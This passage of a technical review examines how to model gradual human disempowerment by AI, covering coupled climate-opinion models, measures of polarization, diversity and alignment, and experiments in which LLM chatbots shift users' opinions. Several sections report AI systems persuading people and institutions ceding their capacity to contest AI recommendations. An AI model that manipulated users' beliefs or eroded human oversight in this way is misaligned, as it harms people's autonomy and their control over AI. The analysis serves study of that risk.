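| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0 °C | Technology stays expensive and ineffective |
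| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1 °C | People get used to warming, and politics responds slowly |
| Little and late | 2% | 3.6 °C | Opinion groups rarely mix, and politics responds slowly |

Opinion and policy develop similarly in the modal and technical-challenges paths, yet warming differs by 0.7 °C, so even a perfect cultural module would not have helped to tell them apart. But segregation between opinion groups is one of the features that distinguish the worst group of paths, and a model with a single well-mixed share of supporters cannot represent that segregation.

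### Two opinion categories against 100

These studies varied the parameters of their opinion models but did not test whether a more detailed description of opinion would have changed the projected warming. In *When Simple is Enough*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) tested this for two opinion models, each coupled to a climate model and to a model of forest and grassland.

The first opinion model extends the imitation equation to $N$ categories with positions $m_i$ spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The share of people in category $i$ follows

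$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\kappa\,x_i\,(U_i-\bar U),$$

where $U_i$ is the payoff of that category and $\bar U$ the population average. Categories with above-average payoffs grow. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues compared $N=2$ with $N=100$. In the climate version, the payoff includes mitigation costs, perceived warming and conformity, as in the model of Bury and colleagues, and emissions are proportional to $1-\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the mean opinion. In the forest version, the payoff is $r_0(2F-1)m_i$, where $F$ is the share of land under forest, so people come to favour forest when it covers more than half the land. The forest follows

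$$\frac{dF}{dt}=w(F)\,F(1-F)-vF+h\,\bar m.$$

Here $w(F)$ is the rate at which trees colonise grassland, $v$ is the rate at which forest reverts to grassland, and $h$ is the strength of opinion's influence.

The second opinion model is a continuous-time relative of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With $\lambda_i$ for stubbornness, as before,

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=\Psi\Big\{(1-\lambda_i)\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-|X_i-X_j|/A}(X_j-X_i)+R\Big]+\lambda_i\,(x_i^0-X_i)\Big\}.$$

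People listen more to those with similar opinions, return towards a private opinion $x_i^0$, and respond to a pressure $R$ that depends on the temperature or the forest. $\Psi$ sets the overall speed. In the detailed version, the environment responds to the average of the opinions $X_i$. The binary version converts each opinion to −1 or 1, according to its sign, before averaging.

To compare two trajectories, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues use the relative integrated absolute error,

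$$\text{RIAE}=\frac{\int|f_1(t)-f_2(t)|\,dt}{\int|f_{\text{ref}}(t)|\,dt},$$

which divides the total gap between the trajectories by the total size of a reference trajectory, usually one of the two. They start measuring when they switch on the opinion model, which is 2017 in the climate simulations, and stop in 2200 or when the forest has settled. They varied one parameter at a time and kept the rest at standard values.

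| Opinion model and environment | Usual error | Where the error was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, climate | Below 15% | A few parameter values |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, climate | Below 10% | Very high susceptibility to influence |
| Imitation, forest | Below 10% | Weak response of opinion to the forest, or strong influence on it |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, forest | Very small for the forest, higher for opinion | Very slow forest turnover |

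They recommend using two opinion categories when susceptibility is moderate and the ecosystem turns over at an appreciable rate, and the full range of opinions otherwise, especially near tipping points. They present the two-category version as a practical substitute and do not claim that it is equivalent to the full version.

The result is encouraging, but parts of the test were easy to pass. One reason is that opinion has little effect in the forest equation. At the standard parameter values, with $h=0.01$, forest covers 97% of the land if opinion is neutral, 100% if support for forest is unanimous, and 93% if opposition is unanimous. Any two opinion models would therefore agree on forest cover to within about 7 percentage points. The equation as printed also lets forest cover exceed 100% when $v$ is smaller than $h\bar m$. Unless the simulations capped forest cover, this may account for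 some of the large errors at very slow turnover.

Mean opinion is a harder test, and in the forest version of the imitation model one can work out where the error comes from. The mean follows

$$\frac{d\bar m}{dt}=\kappa\,r_0\,(2F-1)\,V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of opinion. With two categories, $V$ is always $1-\bar m^2$, so the equation closes. With 100 categories, $V$ depends on the whole distribution. If opinions start evenly spread over the categories, $V$ is 1 in the binary version and 0.34 in the detailed one, so the binary mean initially moves about three times as fast. Suppose the forest changes so little that $\kappa r_0(2F-1)$ stays at 0.05. After 20 units of time, mean opinion is 0.76 in the binary version and 0.32 in the detailed one.

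The RIAE can hide such a gap because both versions eventually reach near-unanimous support for forest. After that, each further unit of time adds to the denominator but hardly anything to the numerator. In this example, the error is 31% over 200 units of time and 8% over 1,000. The early gap is more useful than the RIAE to a modeller who wants to know when public opinion will pass 50%.

Percentage errors in temperature need similar care. If warming averages 2.5 °C between 2017 and 2200, a 15% error is an average gap of almost 0.4 °C, more than a quarter of the difference Bury and colleagues found between very fast and generational learning.

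In the Friedkin–Johnsen comparison, the binary version still simulates every person's continuous opinion and only rounds the results, so the comparison does not test a reduced model. Rounding can cause large errors. If everyone's opinion were 0.1, the detailed version would cut emissions by 55% and the binary one by 100%. The errors in the simulations were small, probably because most opinions were near the ends of the scale.

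The most important limitation for a model of disempowerment is that the environment responds only to mean opinion in both versions. A polarized population and a uniformly neutral one produce the same emissions, so the study can't show whether two categories are enough when polarization itself has consequences, such as blocked legislation. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also note that the RIAE does not measure differences in variance or extreme outcomes. They did not test whether the binary version reproduces early-warning signs of a tipping point, such as rising variance.

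### A committed minority and the date of tipping

Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, model a population in which inaction is the convention and a committed minority always argues for climate action. Everyone else remembers the last 25 opinions they heard and voices the more common one. If people hear the pro-action opinion a fraction $r$ of the time, the fraction of the time they voice it settles at

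$$\Psi(r)=C+(1-C)\,\Phi(r),$$

where $C$ is the size of the committed minority and $\Phi(r)$ is the probability that most of 25 memories favour action, if each does so with probability $r$. In a steady state people voice the opinion as often as they hear it, so $\Psi(r)=r$. Below $C\approx0.31$, the convention of inaction can survive. Above it, that steady state disappears in a fold, and everyone comes to support action.

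The minority starts at 10%. Each extreme weather event adds 1.4 percentage points, and this effect halves in just under a year, so reaching the threshold takes the equivalent of about 15 fresh events. At the model's event rates, the average accumulated effect equals about six fresh events at today's temperatures and nine at 5 °C of warming, so a version with average weather would never tip. With random weather, about 40% of 10,000 simulations tipped because many events fell close together. Wyse and colleagues chose parameters that would make roughly half the simulations tip, so that percentage is not a forecast. They describe all their results as qualitative.

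The date of tipping has a large effect on later temperature. In the simulation with the lowest final temperature, the convention flipped around 2030, and emissions then followed the most ambitious scenario of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When the convention never flipped, the median warming in 2100 was 4.9 °C. Most flips came too late to change temperatures in 2100 by much. Knowing that opinion will eventually tip is thus of little use without the date, which reduced models often get wrong near a fold.

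Wyse and colleagues treat opinion as the fast variable and assume that it is always at its steady state. Bury and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their model, keeping opinion at its steady state would require the whole population to change its behaviour within about five years, which they consider implausible. The two assumptions are compatible if people change their views quickly and their cars and heating systems slowly, but Wyse and colleagues also let emissions follow opinion immediately. In a run of their model that tips around 2090, emissions fall from about 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to below zero in a single daily time step. Beckage and colleagues limit the change in emissions to 5% a year, so halving them would take more than 13 years.

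The flip is also permanent, because nobody in the model is committed to inaction. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a second committed minority might make it reversible. Any realistic model of opposition to AI would probably need this second minority, since some people and companies will keep promoting AI whatever the majority thinks.

### Limits of the climate analogy

Climate modellers can test the physical half of their models separately. They have a long record of thermometer readings to compare it with, and most of its equations come from physics. When Bury and colleagues fed standard emission scenarios into their simple Earth system model, its projections matched those of much larger climate models. Wyse and colleagues use only two equations for the climate, yet their projections for 2100 are within about 0.5 °C of the Intergovernmental Panel's in most scenarios. So if a coupled model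 gives strange results, researchers have good reason to suspect the social half first.

A model of disempowerment has no part as well established as the physics in a climate model. Economists disagree about how wages respond to automation, and no accepted equation describes how closely policy follows public opinion. An error in any of the three modules could look like an error in another.

Moore and colleagues' attempt to fit their social and political modules to data shows how hard this is. They used eight years of opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries to constrain nine parameters. The data suggested that people rarely change groups and that the weather has little effect on their views. But several explanations fitted about equally well, including segregated opinion groups, weak persuasion and people getting used to warmer weather. As with the fitted epidemics, a good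 match to the past would not show which mechanism is right. The data constrained the political parameters even less, although there was some sign of status quo bias. Surveys about AI cover a shorter period, and human influence on policy has no measure as simple as a carbon price.

The climate is also unusually insensitive to brief errors in modelled opinion, because carbon dioxide accumulates over decades and the errors largely average out before they affect the temperature. An election or a stock market, by contrast, can turn a brief swing in opinion into a lasting change. Companies and governments can also try to change people's minds, whereas warming affects opinion only through what people notice or expect. Modellers therefore can't apply the 15% figure to disempowerment, but they can reuse the method if they repeat the comparison with their chosen economic and political equations and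 let the state respond to polarization as well as to mean opinion.

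## Measuring culture by diversity, polarization or alignment with a dominant source

A government in a coupled model can respond to polarization only if the modeller has a formula for it. Researchers have proposed many formulas for polarization and for opinion diversity, and different formulas can rank the same populations in opposite orders. Alignment with a dominant source has a simpler formula but is harder to interpret.

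### Diversity and dispersion

If people choose among separate opinions and a share $p_i$ of them holds opinion $i$, the chance that two random people disagree is

$$D=1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

Starnini and colleagues describe two related measures. The effective number of opinions, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, is 2 for an even split between two opinions and 1.22 for a split of 90% to 10%. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, is more sensitive to rare opinions. If 90% of people agree and the other 10% go from sharing one alternative to splitting evenly over ten, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56, but the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree rises only from 0.180 to 0.189. Entropy is therefore the better measure for someone worried about rare views dying out.

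None of these measures takes account of how far apart the opinions are. For opinions $x_i$ on a scale from −1 to 1 with mean $m$, the variance does:

$$V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(x_i-m)^2.$$

The variance of opinions equals half the average squared difference between the opinions of two randomly chosen people, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when half the population is at each end of the opinion scale.

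Starnini and colleagues give an example in which the choice of measure determines which of two populations looks more uniform. In the first, 85% of people are at −1 and 15% are at 1. In the second, 80% are at 0, with 10% at each of −1 and 1. Two random people disagree 26% of the time in the first population and 34% in the second, so the first looks more uniform. But its variance is higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.20, because all its disagreements are between opposite ends of the scale.

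### Polarization

Economists have tried to capture something more specific than spread. In the approach that Esteban and Ray (2010), in *Comparing Polarization Measures*, review, tension in a society depends on how far people are from their opponents and how strongly they identify with their own camp. On a scale from −1 to 1, their measure for separate camps is

$$P_\alpha=2^{\alpha}\sum_{i,j}p_i^{1+\alpha}\,p_j\,|x_i-x_j|.$$

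The distance $|x_i-x_j|$ represents alienation, and the extra factor $p_i^{\alpha}$ represents identification, which is stronger in larger camps. With $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the average distance between two random people. In the version for continuous distributions, Esteban and Ray require $\alpha$ to be between 0.25 and 1. With $\alpha$ below 0.25, the measure could fall when each half of an evenly spread population gathered slightly around its own centre, even though this creates two camps.

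The measure can move in the opposite direction to the variance. Suppose two equal camps are at −0.6 and 0.6, and half of each camp's members move, one by one, to the nearer end of the scale. The variance rises throughout, from 0.36 to 0.68, but polarization with $\alpha=1$ falls from 0.60 to 0.45 because two large camps have become four smaller ones. Polarization reaches 1 only when the remaining members have also moved to the ends.

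*Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) argues that "polarization" covers nine separate properties. Four can be measured without dividing people into groups: the distance between the two most extreme opinions, the average distance from the mean, the share of possible opinions that at least one person holds, and the number of gaps between the opinions held. The other five describe groups: how many there are, how little they overlap, how far apart their averages are, how much the members of each group agree, and how equal the groups are in size. Any two of the nine can change independently. Esteban and Ray's measure combines at least three: distinct groups, distance between them and agreement within them.

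Measuring polarization by a single property can be misleading. In US survey data, Bramson and colleagues counted each peak in the distribution of political views on a seven-point scale as a group. In 1996 the share of respondents who called themselves conservative rose from 16.3% to 18.4% and overtook the share who were slightly conservative. This created a second peak, so the number of groups doubled. But about half of the increase came from the extremely conservative category, so polarization by this measure rose partly because people had become less extreme.

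### Alignment with the source

Let $s$ be the position of the dominant source. Alignment is one minus the average distance to it, divided by the length of the scale:

$$A=1-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N|x_i-s|.$$

Starnini and colleagues use "alignment" for something else, namely correlation between a person's opinions on different issues or between the opinions of neighbours.

When the source is at 1, alignment is $(1+m)/2$, which is the mean opinion rescaled. The mean no longer determines alignment if the source is inside the scale. For example, with $s=0$, alignment is 1 when everyone is at 0 but 0.5 when half the population is at each end, although the mean is 0 in both cases.

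The table compares the measures for a source at 1. The even spread has a tenth of the population at the centre of each of ten equal intervals on the scale.

| Population | Alignment | Chance of disagreement | Variance | Polarization ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
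| Camps at −0.577 and 0.577 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Camps at −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only alignment distinguishes the first two populations, but it is the same for the last four, whose variances range from 0 to 1. The even spread and the moderate camps also have the same variance, although the camps are more than four times as polarized.

The polarization of the even spread depends on the number of intervals. With 20 intervals it would be half as large, because each person would share a position with half as many others. Esteban and Ray's continuous version uses the density of opinions instead, which solves this problem but gives an infinite value for camps whose members agree exactly. A modeller who compares polarization across simulations should therefore fix the intervals in advance.

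### Predicting the measure's own future

Each state variable in a coupled model needs an equation, which is easier to derive for some measures of culture than for others. If the dominant source is at the end of the opinion scale, alignment with it follows a closed equation whenever the mean opinion does. As earlier examples showed, this is exact in several models but fails if people differ in stubbornness or listen selectively.

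Diversity does worse once a source is present, because an equation for diversity alone can't predict how it changes. Suppose people hold one of two opinions and copy a source with probability 0.1, with no spontaneous switching. Two random people disagree 32% of the time whether 20% or 80% of people agree with the source, so diversity is the same in both cases. As people copy the source, however, diversity rises at a rate of 0.096 in the first case and falls at a rate of 0.024 in the second.

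The variance has the same weakness, since its equation in the earlier media module contains the mean, but the mean and variance together form a closed pair. Polarization is the hardest to predict because it depends on how many people share each position, which a short list of averages can't determine. Assuming a Beta distribution, as Zanella did, would again fail if people formed separate camps.

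### What the economy and the state respond to

Alignment is the better measure for elections and referendums, because they depend on which side people are on. In a political equation about votes, the share of people on the source's side is a more useful measure of alignment than average distance from the source. If 60% of people are at 0.1 and 40% are at −0.9, alignment with a source at 1 is only 0.35 when measured by average distance, yet the source's side would win a referendum. Average distance may suit boycotts or protests better, because these depend on how strongly people feel.

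Measures of diversity and polarization can miss a large change in a country's average opinion. Bramson and colleagues examined American views on women's roles, on a scale from 1 for equal roles to 7 for the view that women belong at home. The average fell from 3.92 in 1972 to 1.98 in 2008, but many of their polarization measures hardly changed.

The case for measuring polarization is strongest when an equation describes conflict or deadlock. Esteban and Ray note that researchers first tried to explain civil conflict by inequality and then by ethnic diversity, neither of which captures deep social divisions. Two people chosen at random have a 90% chance of disagreeing if there are ten equal groups and only a 50% chance if there are two, but two groups are more likely to have a confrontation that splits the whole society. Esteban and Ray's polarization measure also has some theoretical support,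 because it appears in the solutions of formal models in which groups compete for power or resources.

It is harder to name an institution that responds directly to diversity. Diversity could still be worth including because a society where people hold many different opinions has more alternatives if a widely shared belief turns out to be harmful. Diversity would then affect how well human influence recovers from a loss more than how quickly the loss occurs.

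### Measuring the candidates

Of the three measures, polarization has the longest record. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates it for 92 countries over 49 years. The estimates include affective polarization, which is hostility between groups rather than difference of opinion. A modeller could use them to test a political equation, but would have to define polarization in the same way.

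Measuring alignment requires knowing the source's position as well as people's opinions. An AI system's position is hard to determine. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the opinions a language model states are a poor guide to the bias in its edits. A system that adapts its position to each user has no single position to measure.

Surveys can measure diversity fairly easily, but researchers increasingly study it in text, and AI changes the text they measure. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays on a question that called for an answer for or against. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of an LLM than among people who wrote without one. The essays did not convey what the users thought, so a model fitted to such texts would show a loss of disagreement that might not have occurred among the writers.

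Comparing groups is also harder with text. *More Is Not More* (2026) notes that machine learning has measures for variety within a set of texts but no established measure for how much two sets complement each other. If two communities adopted different AI systems, each could become more uniform while still differing from the other. Averaging the diversity within each community would miss that difference.

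### Agreement without influence

A source may align closely with its audience because it follows them, so high alignment does not show that the source has influenced anyone. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it with a chatbot, and others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's stance shifted substantially towards theirs, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the user.

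People and AI may also agree because both respond to the same facts and arguments. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six LLMs, either about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. They compared the changes in opinion with those from deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the policy conversations, but not in the control group. So some of the movement towards an AI's position may resemble the change that an informed discussion would produce. The correlation does not prove this, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, because an LLM could produce the same changes by other means.

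Sensitivity, the change in opinion that results from a small change in the source's position, is a better measure of influence. In the earlier example of AI editing, it is 0.29. If average opinion starts at −0.6 and the AI is at 1, opinion settles at −0.14 and alignment is only 0.43, even though the AI has moved the average by almost half a point. If an AI instead repeats each user's own opinion back to them, alignment is perfect but sensitivity is zero.

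To measure sensitivity, researchers have to vary the source. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with spoken conversations. Some participants talked to an LLM with no assigned direction, while others talked to one that took the position that something had gone "too far" or "not far enough". All three versions changed opinions compared with a control group, and the "not far enough" version had particularly strong effects, even on people who initially disagreed. If researchers also placed the AI's stances on the same scale as the opinions, they could divide the difference in final opinion by the difference in stance to get the sensitivity.

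Such an experiment measures the effect of one conversation on one person. The effect across a society could be larger, because people repeat what they hear, or smaller, because the effects of a conversation fade. Updates to widely used AI models might provide a natural experiment on a larger scale, if researchers know how an update changed the model's position and can rule out the effects of other events at the same time.

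### Experiments on AI use and opinion diversity

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that different LLMs give similar answers to open-ended questions, and that their answers to creativity tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. This evidence further supports treating several AI systems as one dominant source, but it does not show that the people who use them become more alike.

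In the experiment of Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with LLMs changed opinions but do not seem to have made them more uniform. Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for US political issues and 1.30 points for AI policy, although some of this is probably ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. The standard deviation of opinions rose slightly, by 0.11 and 0.10 points respectively, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original deliberative polls. The increase was not significantly different from that in the control group ($p=0.07$). The six LLMs had similar effects, with no robust differences on any topic.

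*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a similar result for values. In a preregistered study of 200 US adults, people who thought through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to personal concerns than people who used a non-interactive AI. All three chatbots shifted people's values in the same direction, but there was no detectable convergence in those values or in the advice people later wrote. The shift had receded by the next task.

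AI can increase the variety of what people say. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students spent four days in online discussions, some of which included AI agents. The average similarity between the students' posts was 0.40 without AI and 0.30 to 0.31 with it. One likely reason is that the agents kept conversations going, since the share of students who received no reply fell from 63% to between 21% and 27%. In separate simulations, discussions among AI agents were much more uniform than human ones, so a source with little variety can still broaden a discussion. However, similarity between posts mainly reflects the range of topics and ideas, so the students could have raised more issues while still agreeing on all of them.

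The evidence for homogenization is weaker or less direct. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people wrote with a biased AI assistant and then gave survey answers closer to its bias. This shows influence, but a shift in one direction does not by itself reduce the spread of opinions, though a shared bias might eventually make them more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found losses of conceptual diversity in real chat logs that coincided with releases of new LLM versions. It calls this partial support for its hypothesis that feedback between people and AI can entrench false beliefs. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, which would change the logs even if nobody's beliefs changed.

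Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, show how much the choice of measure can affect such results. They arranged 25 positions in a grid and passed statements about the health risks of red meat between neighbours for eight rounds. At each position, a person or the AI model Grok chose and rewrote a statement the group would be likely to accept. An LLM then coded each statement as −1, 0 or 1.

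| Participants | Final variance | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| AI only, average of 21 runs | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Half people, half AI | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Gaubert and colleagues measure polarization by the variance, which was lowest in the mixed network. But the mixed network also came closest to having echo chambers as Starnini and colleagues define them, by a high correlation between people's opinions and those of their neighbours. It had little disagreement overall, and similar statements clustered together. No statements against the claim remained in it, which neither measure shows.

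These figures are too uncertain to show how AI affects diversity. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each and describe the results as preliminary. The confidence interval for the AI-only runs implies that the final variance has a standard deviation of about 0.3 across runs, which is larger than the gap between the human and mixed networks. Participants also wrote what they thought others would accept rather than what they believed.

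### Simulated groups with neutral and personalized LLMs

Simulations can cover many more conditions than experiments with people. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) report 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements. LLMs played all the participants, who exchanged ratings and short explanations in pairs over several rounds. In most conditions, participants also consulted an LLM adviser that was instructed to be neutral, to agree or to disagree. The adviser received the participant's profile, their previous answer, or neither. Some groups contained only similar participants, while others were mixed.

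Grisold and Schneider measured influence as the difference between the final average rating with and without the adviser, on a five-point scale. An adviser without personal information had the following effects:

| Instruction to the adviser | Similar people | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Be neutral | 0.123 | 0.069 |
| Disagree | 0.128 | 0.123 |

When the disagreeing adviser also had the person's profile, its effect in mixed groups rose to 0.211. Profiles mattered much less when the adviser was neutral. A coupled model might therefore need separate parameters for how much information an AI system has about people and how strongly it takes sides.

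The neutral adviser's larger effect among similar people is harder to interpret. Grisold and Schneider suggest that such groups develop stronger views through discussion and that a neutral voice moves them back towards the middle. This is plausible, but their measure ignores the direction of the shift and the spread of opinions, so it cannot show whether the adviser changed diversity. Even an adviser with no effect would score above zero, because two sets of discussions without an adviser would also differ a little by chance.

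More basically, simulated people may not disagree in the way real people do. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found much less variety in the answers of LLM personas than in real human opinions, and minority views sometimes vanished. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, simulated populations began a debate on electric-car subsidies with a standard deviation of 0.47. After 20 rounds it was between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on which of six LLMs played the people. Repeated surveys without any discussion raised the standard deviation to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and reduced it to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. A simulation of this kind can therefore lose diversity for reasons unrelated to the AI adviser under study.

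On current evidence, modellers should not assume that AI use reduces opinion diversity. People's opinions can shift towards a source without becoming more uniform, at least over the minutes or days that the experiments lasted. The effect of years of use is unknown, so it seems better to test both positive and negative effects on diversity.

### Choosing one variable or two

If a coupled model can include only one cultural variable, alignment is usually the best choice. It has the simplest equation, responds directly to the source and enters any political equation that depends on votes. Polarization is better for a model of legislative deadlock or civil conflict in which it hardly matters which side prevails. Diversity is suitable as the only variable mainly if the question is whether alternatives survive at all.

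Alignment alone may not distinguish mild support from divided support. With a source at 1, alignment is 0.95 if everyone is at 0.9, and also if 95% of people are at 1 and 5% are at −1. Only the second population has opponents, whom others could copy if the source lost its reach or credibility. Also measuring the variance separates the two cases, because it is 0 in the first and 0.19 in the second.

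The mean and variance are therefore a good default pair when opinions lie on a scale, and the earlier media module already provides equations for both. With only two opinions, the variance adds nothing, because the mean determines it. On a full scale from −1 to 1, $1-m^2$ is the largest variance possible for a given mean, which makes the ratio

$$R=\frac{V}{1-m^2}$$

a useful check. In the earlier example where a source at 0.8 cut the variance from 0.33 to 0.11, the ratio falls only from 0.33 to 0.31, so very little of the loss comes from the source pulling people together.

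An even spread of opinion and two moderate camps can still give the same values for the pair. If the state in the model responds to camps, the modeller needs Esteban and Ray's measure or the share and average opinion of each camp. If people's willingness to listen matters more, the density of active links or the chance that two people are close enough to influence each other may be more useful.

The modeller can measure how sensitive opinions are to the source without adding an equation, by running the coupled model twice, moving the source slightly in the second run and comparing the resulting opinions. The source should keep a fixed position within each run. If it adapted to its audience, the comparison would mix the source's influence on the public with the public's influence on the source.

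## Connecting the cultural variable to the economy and the state

A modeller who has chosen a cultural variable still has to decide how it enters the economic and political equations. Most modellers who have written such equations assume how the variable behaves instead of deriving its behaviour from a model of individuals. This can work if they can measure the variable or if the results hardly depend on the exact form of the equation, but often neither is true.

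### Posited variables in models of disempowerment

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* contains one of the few sets of equations written specifically for disempowerment. Its main variable, $C$, is the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha U_t).$$

$D_t$ is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI in year $t$, and $U_t$ is 1 if they leave their own capacity unused and 0 otherwise. With the paper's values of $\delta=0.08$ and $\alpha=0.09$, institutions that delegate everything lose 17% of their capacity a year, or half of it in under four years. Culture enters the model through salience, the extent to which AI-run media amplify whatever attracts attention. Delegation increases when salience rises or capacity falls.

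The paper gives no formula for delegation and no equation for salience. Its claims that the system has two long-run outcomes and that capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years both depend on the missing delegation formula. If institutions delegated half their decisions and kept using their capacity, that capacity would take 17 years just to halve. Capacity also can't rise, because the bracket in its equation can't exceed 1. The model therefore assumes irreversibility, and this equation can't produce the recovery that the paper reports under its full set of reforms.

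The empirical support is weak too. The paper cites losses of 10–15% a month in people's ability to correct AI decisions, then treats them as 10–15% a year. Compounded over a year, the monthly losses would total 72–86%. The paper also states that US spending on prevention fell from \$150 billion to \$92 billion, and from 86% to 52% of the federal budget, although that budget is trillions of dollars.

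*Memetic Capture*, by the same author, proposes an index of human influence over culture. The index is a weighted average of four numbers: the human share of cultural production, the human share of decisions about what to distribute, the share of social interaction that takes place between humans, and a measure of diversity. The last of these is

$$\pi_d=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{human}}}\Big),$$

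where $H_{\text{AI}}$ is the entropy of AI-generated culture across languages, artistic traditions and values, and $H_{\text{human}}$ is the entropy of human production. If people draw equally on four traditions and AI systems on only two, $\pi_d$ is 0.5. If people then abandon the other two traditions as well, $\pi_d$ rises to 1 even though culture has become less diverse. The paper recognises that the baseline can erode and suggests recalibrating it.

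The index has no equation for how it changes over time, so it can't predict anything by itself. The claim that misalignment spreads from culture to politics and then to the economy remains a verbal argument. A coupled model could supply some of the index's components, since the human share of production falls as AI companies gain attention. It would still need an equation for what people believe.

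### Legitimacy, state power and society power

*A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* has two variables that sound cultural, legitimacy and informational entropy. The others are complexity, pressure and resilience. With a common delay $\delta$, legitimacy $\ell$ follows

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\ell(t)\big[r-a_1C(t-\delta)-a_2H(t-\delta)-a_3P(t-\delta)+a_4R(t-\delta)\big],$$

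where $C$ is complexity, $H$ informational entropy, $P$ pressure and $R$ resilience. The paper derives none of these from individuals. In particular, $H$ has its own growth rate and is not the entropy of any distribution of opinions.

Legitimacy multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so it recovers slowly from a low level. If the bracket is 0.1 a year, legitimacy takes 55 years to rise from 0.1% to 25%. In a noisy voter model where people switch spontaneously at the same rate, support makes the same rise in 3.5 years. A modeller who chose the multiplicative form for convenience would get a nearly permanent loss of legitimacy that is little evidence of how people behave.

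The analysis of delays is more useful, because it applies to any system near a steady state. Suppose a political response would remove a deviation $u$ at rate $a$, but reacts to its value a time $\delta$ earlier:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-a\,u(t-\delta).$$

The response stabilises the system only if the delay $\delta$ is below $\pi/(2a)$, where $a$ is the strength of the response. At $a=0.5$ per year, the limit is 3.1 years, so a government that reacted this strongly to public opinion from four years ago would overshoot by more each time. With a gentler response of $a=0.2$ per year, the limit is 7.9 years. A coupled model with no delays would not capture this way in which a backlash against AI can fail.

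The paper also simulates four scenarios, from stable adaptation to collapse, and explicitly does not calibrate them to history. In the collapse scenario, the instability index levels off at exactly 5. It would equal 5 if complexity, entropy and pressure all reached a ceiling of 5 while legitimacy and resilience fell to zero, so the simulation probably included a cap that is missing from the equations.

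Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction*, use a similar form with only two variables. They build on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that inclusive states depend on a balance between state and society, each constraining the other. With $G$ for the power of the state and $S$ for the power of society, both between 0 and 1, their equations are

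$$\frac{dG}{dt}=G\,(1-G-aS),\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=\rho\,S\,(1-S-bG).$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly society limits the state, $b$ how strongly the state limits society, and $\rho$ how quickly society adjusts. If $a$ and $b$ are both below 1, the two powers always settle at

$$G^*=\frac{1-a}{1-ab},\qquad S^*=\frac{1-b}{1-ab}.$$

There is no tipping point, but the balance can return very slowly after a disturbance when $ab$ is close to 1. With $\rho=1$, an imbalance eventually halves every 2.1 units of time when $a=b=0.5$ and every 27 units when $a=b=0.95$. Kavadar and colleagues illustrate slow convergence with $a=0.48$ and $b=0.55$, but these values are still far from the threshold $ab=1$, and the imbalance halves every 2.2 units.

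Kavadar and colleagues' model could describe gradual disempowerment, though they do not use it for this. Suppose AI lets a state constrain its citizens more effectively, so that $b$ rises while $a$ stays at 0.5. Society's power then falls smoothly, from 0.67 at $b=0.5$ to 0.18 at $b=0.9$ and zero at $b=1$. Kavadar and colleagues exclude values of $b$ of 1 or more because they want to study coexistence, but a modeller interested in disempowerment would have to include them. The modeller would also have to separate opinion from the other sources of society's power, such as money and organisation.

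### Political stress and radicalization

Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, includes a cultural variable that surveys can measure. His index of political stress multiplies three components:

- popular distress, which rises when wages fall relative to output per head and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties
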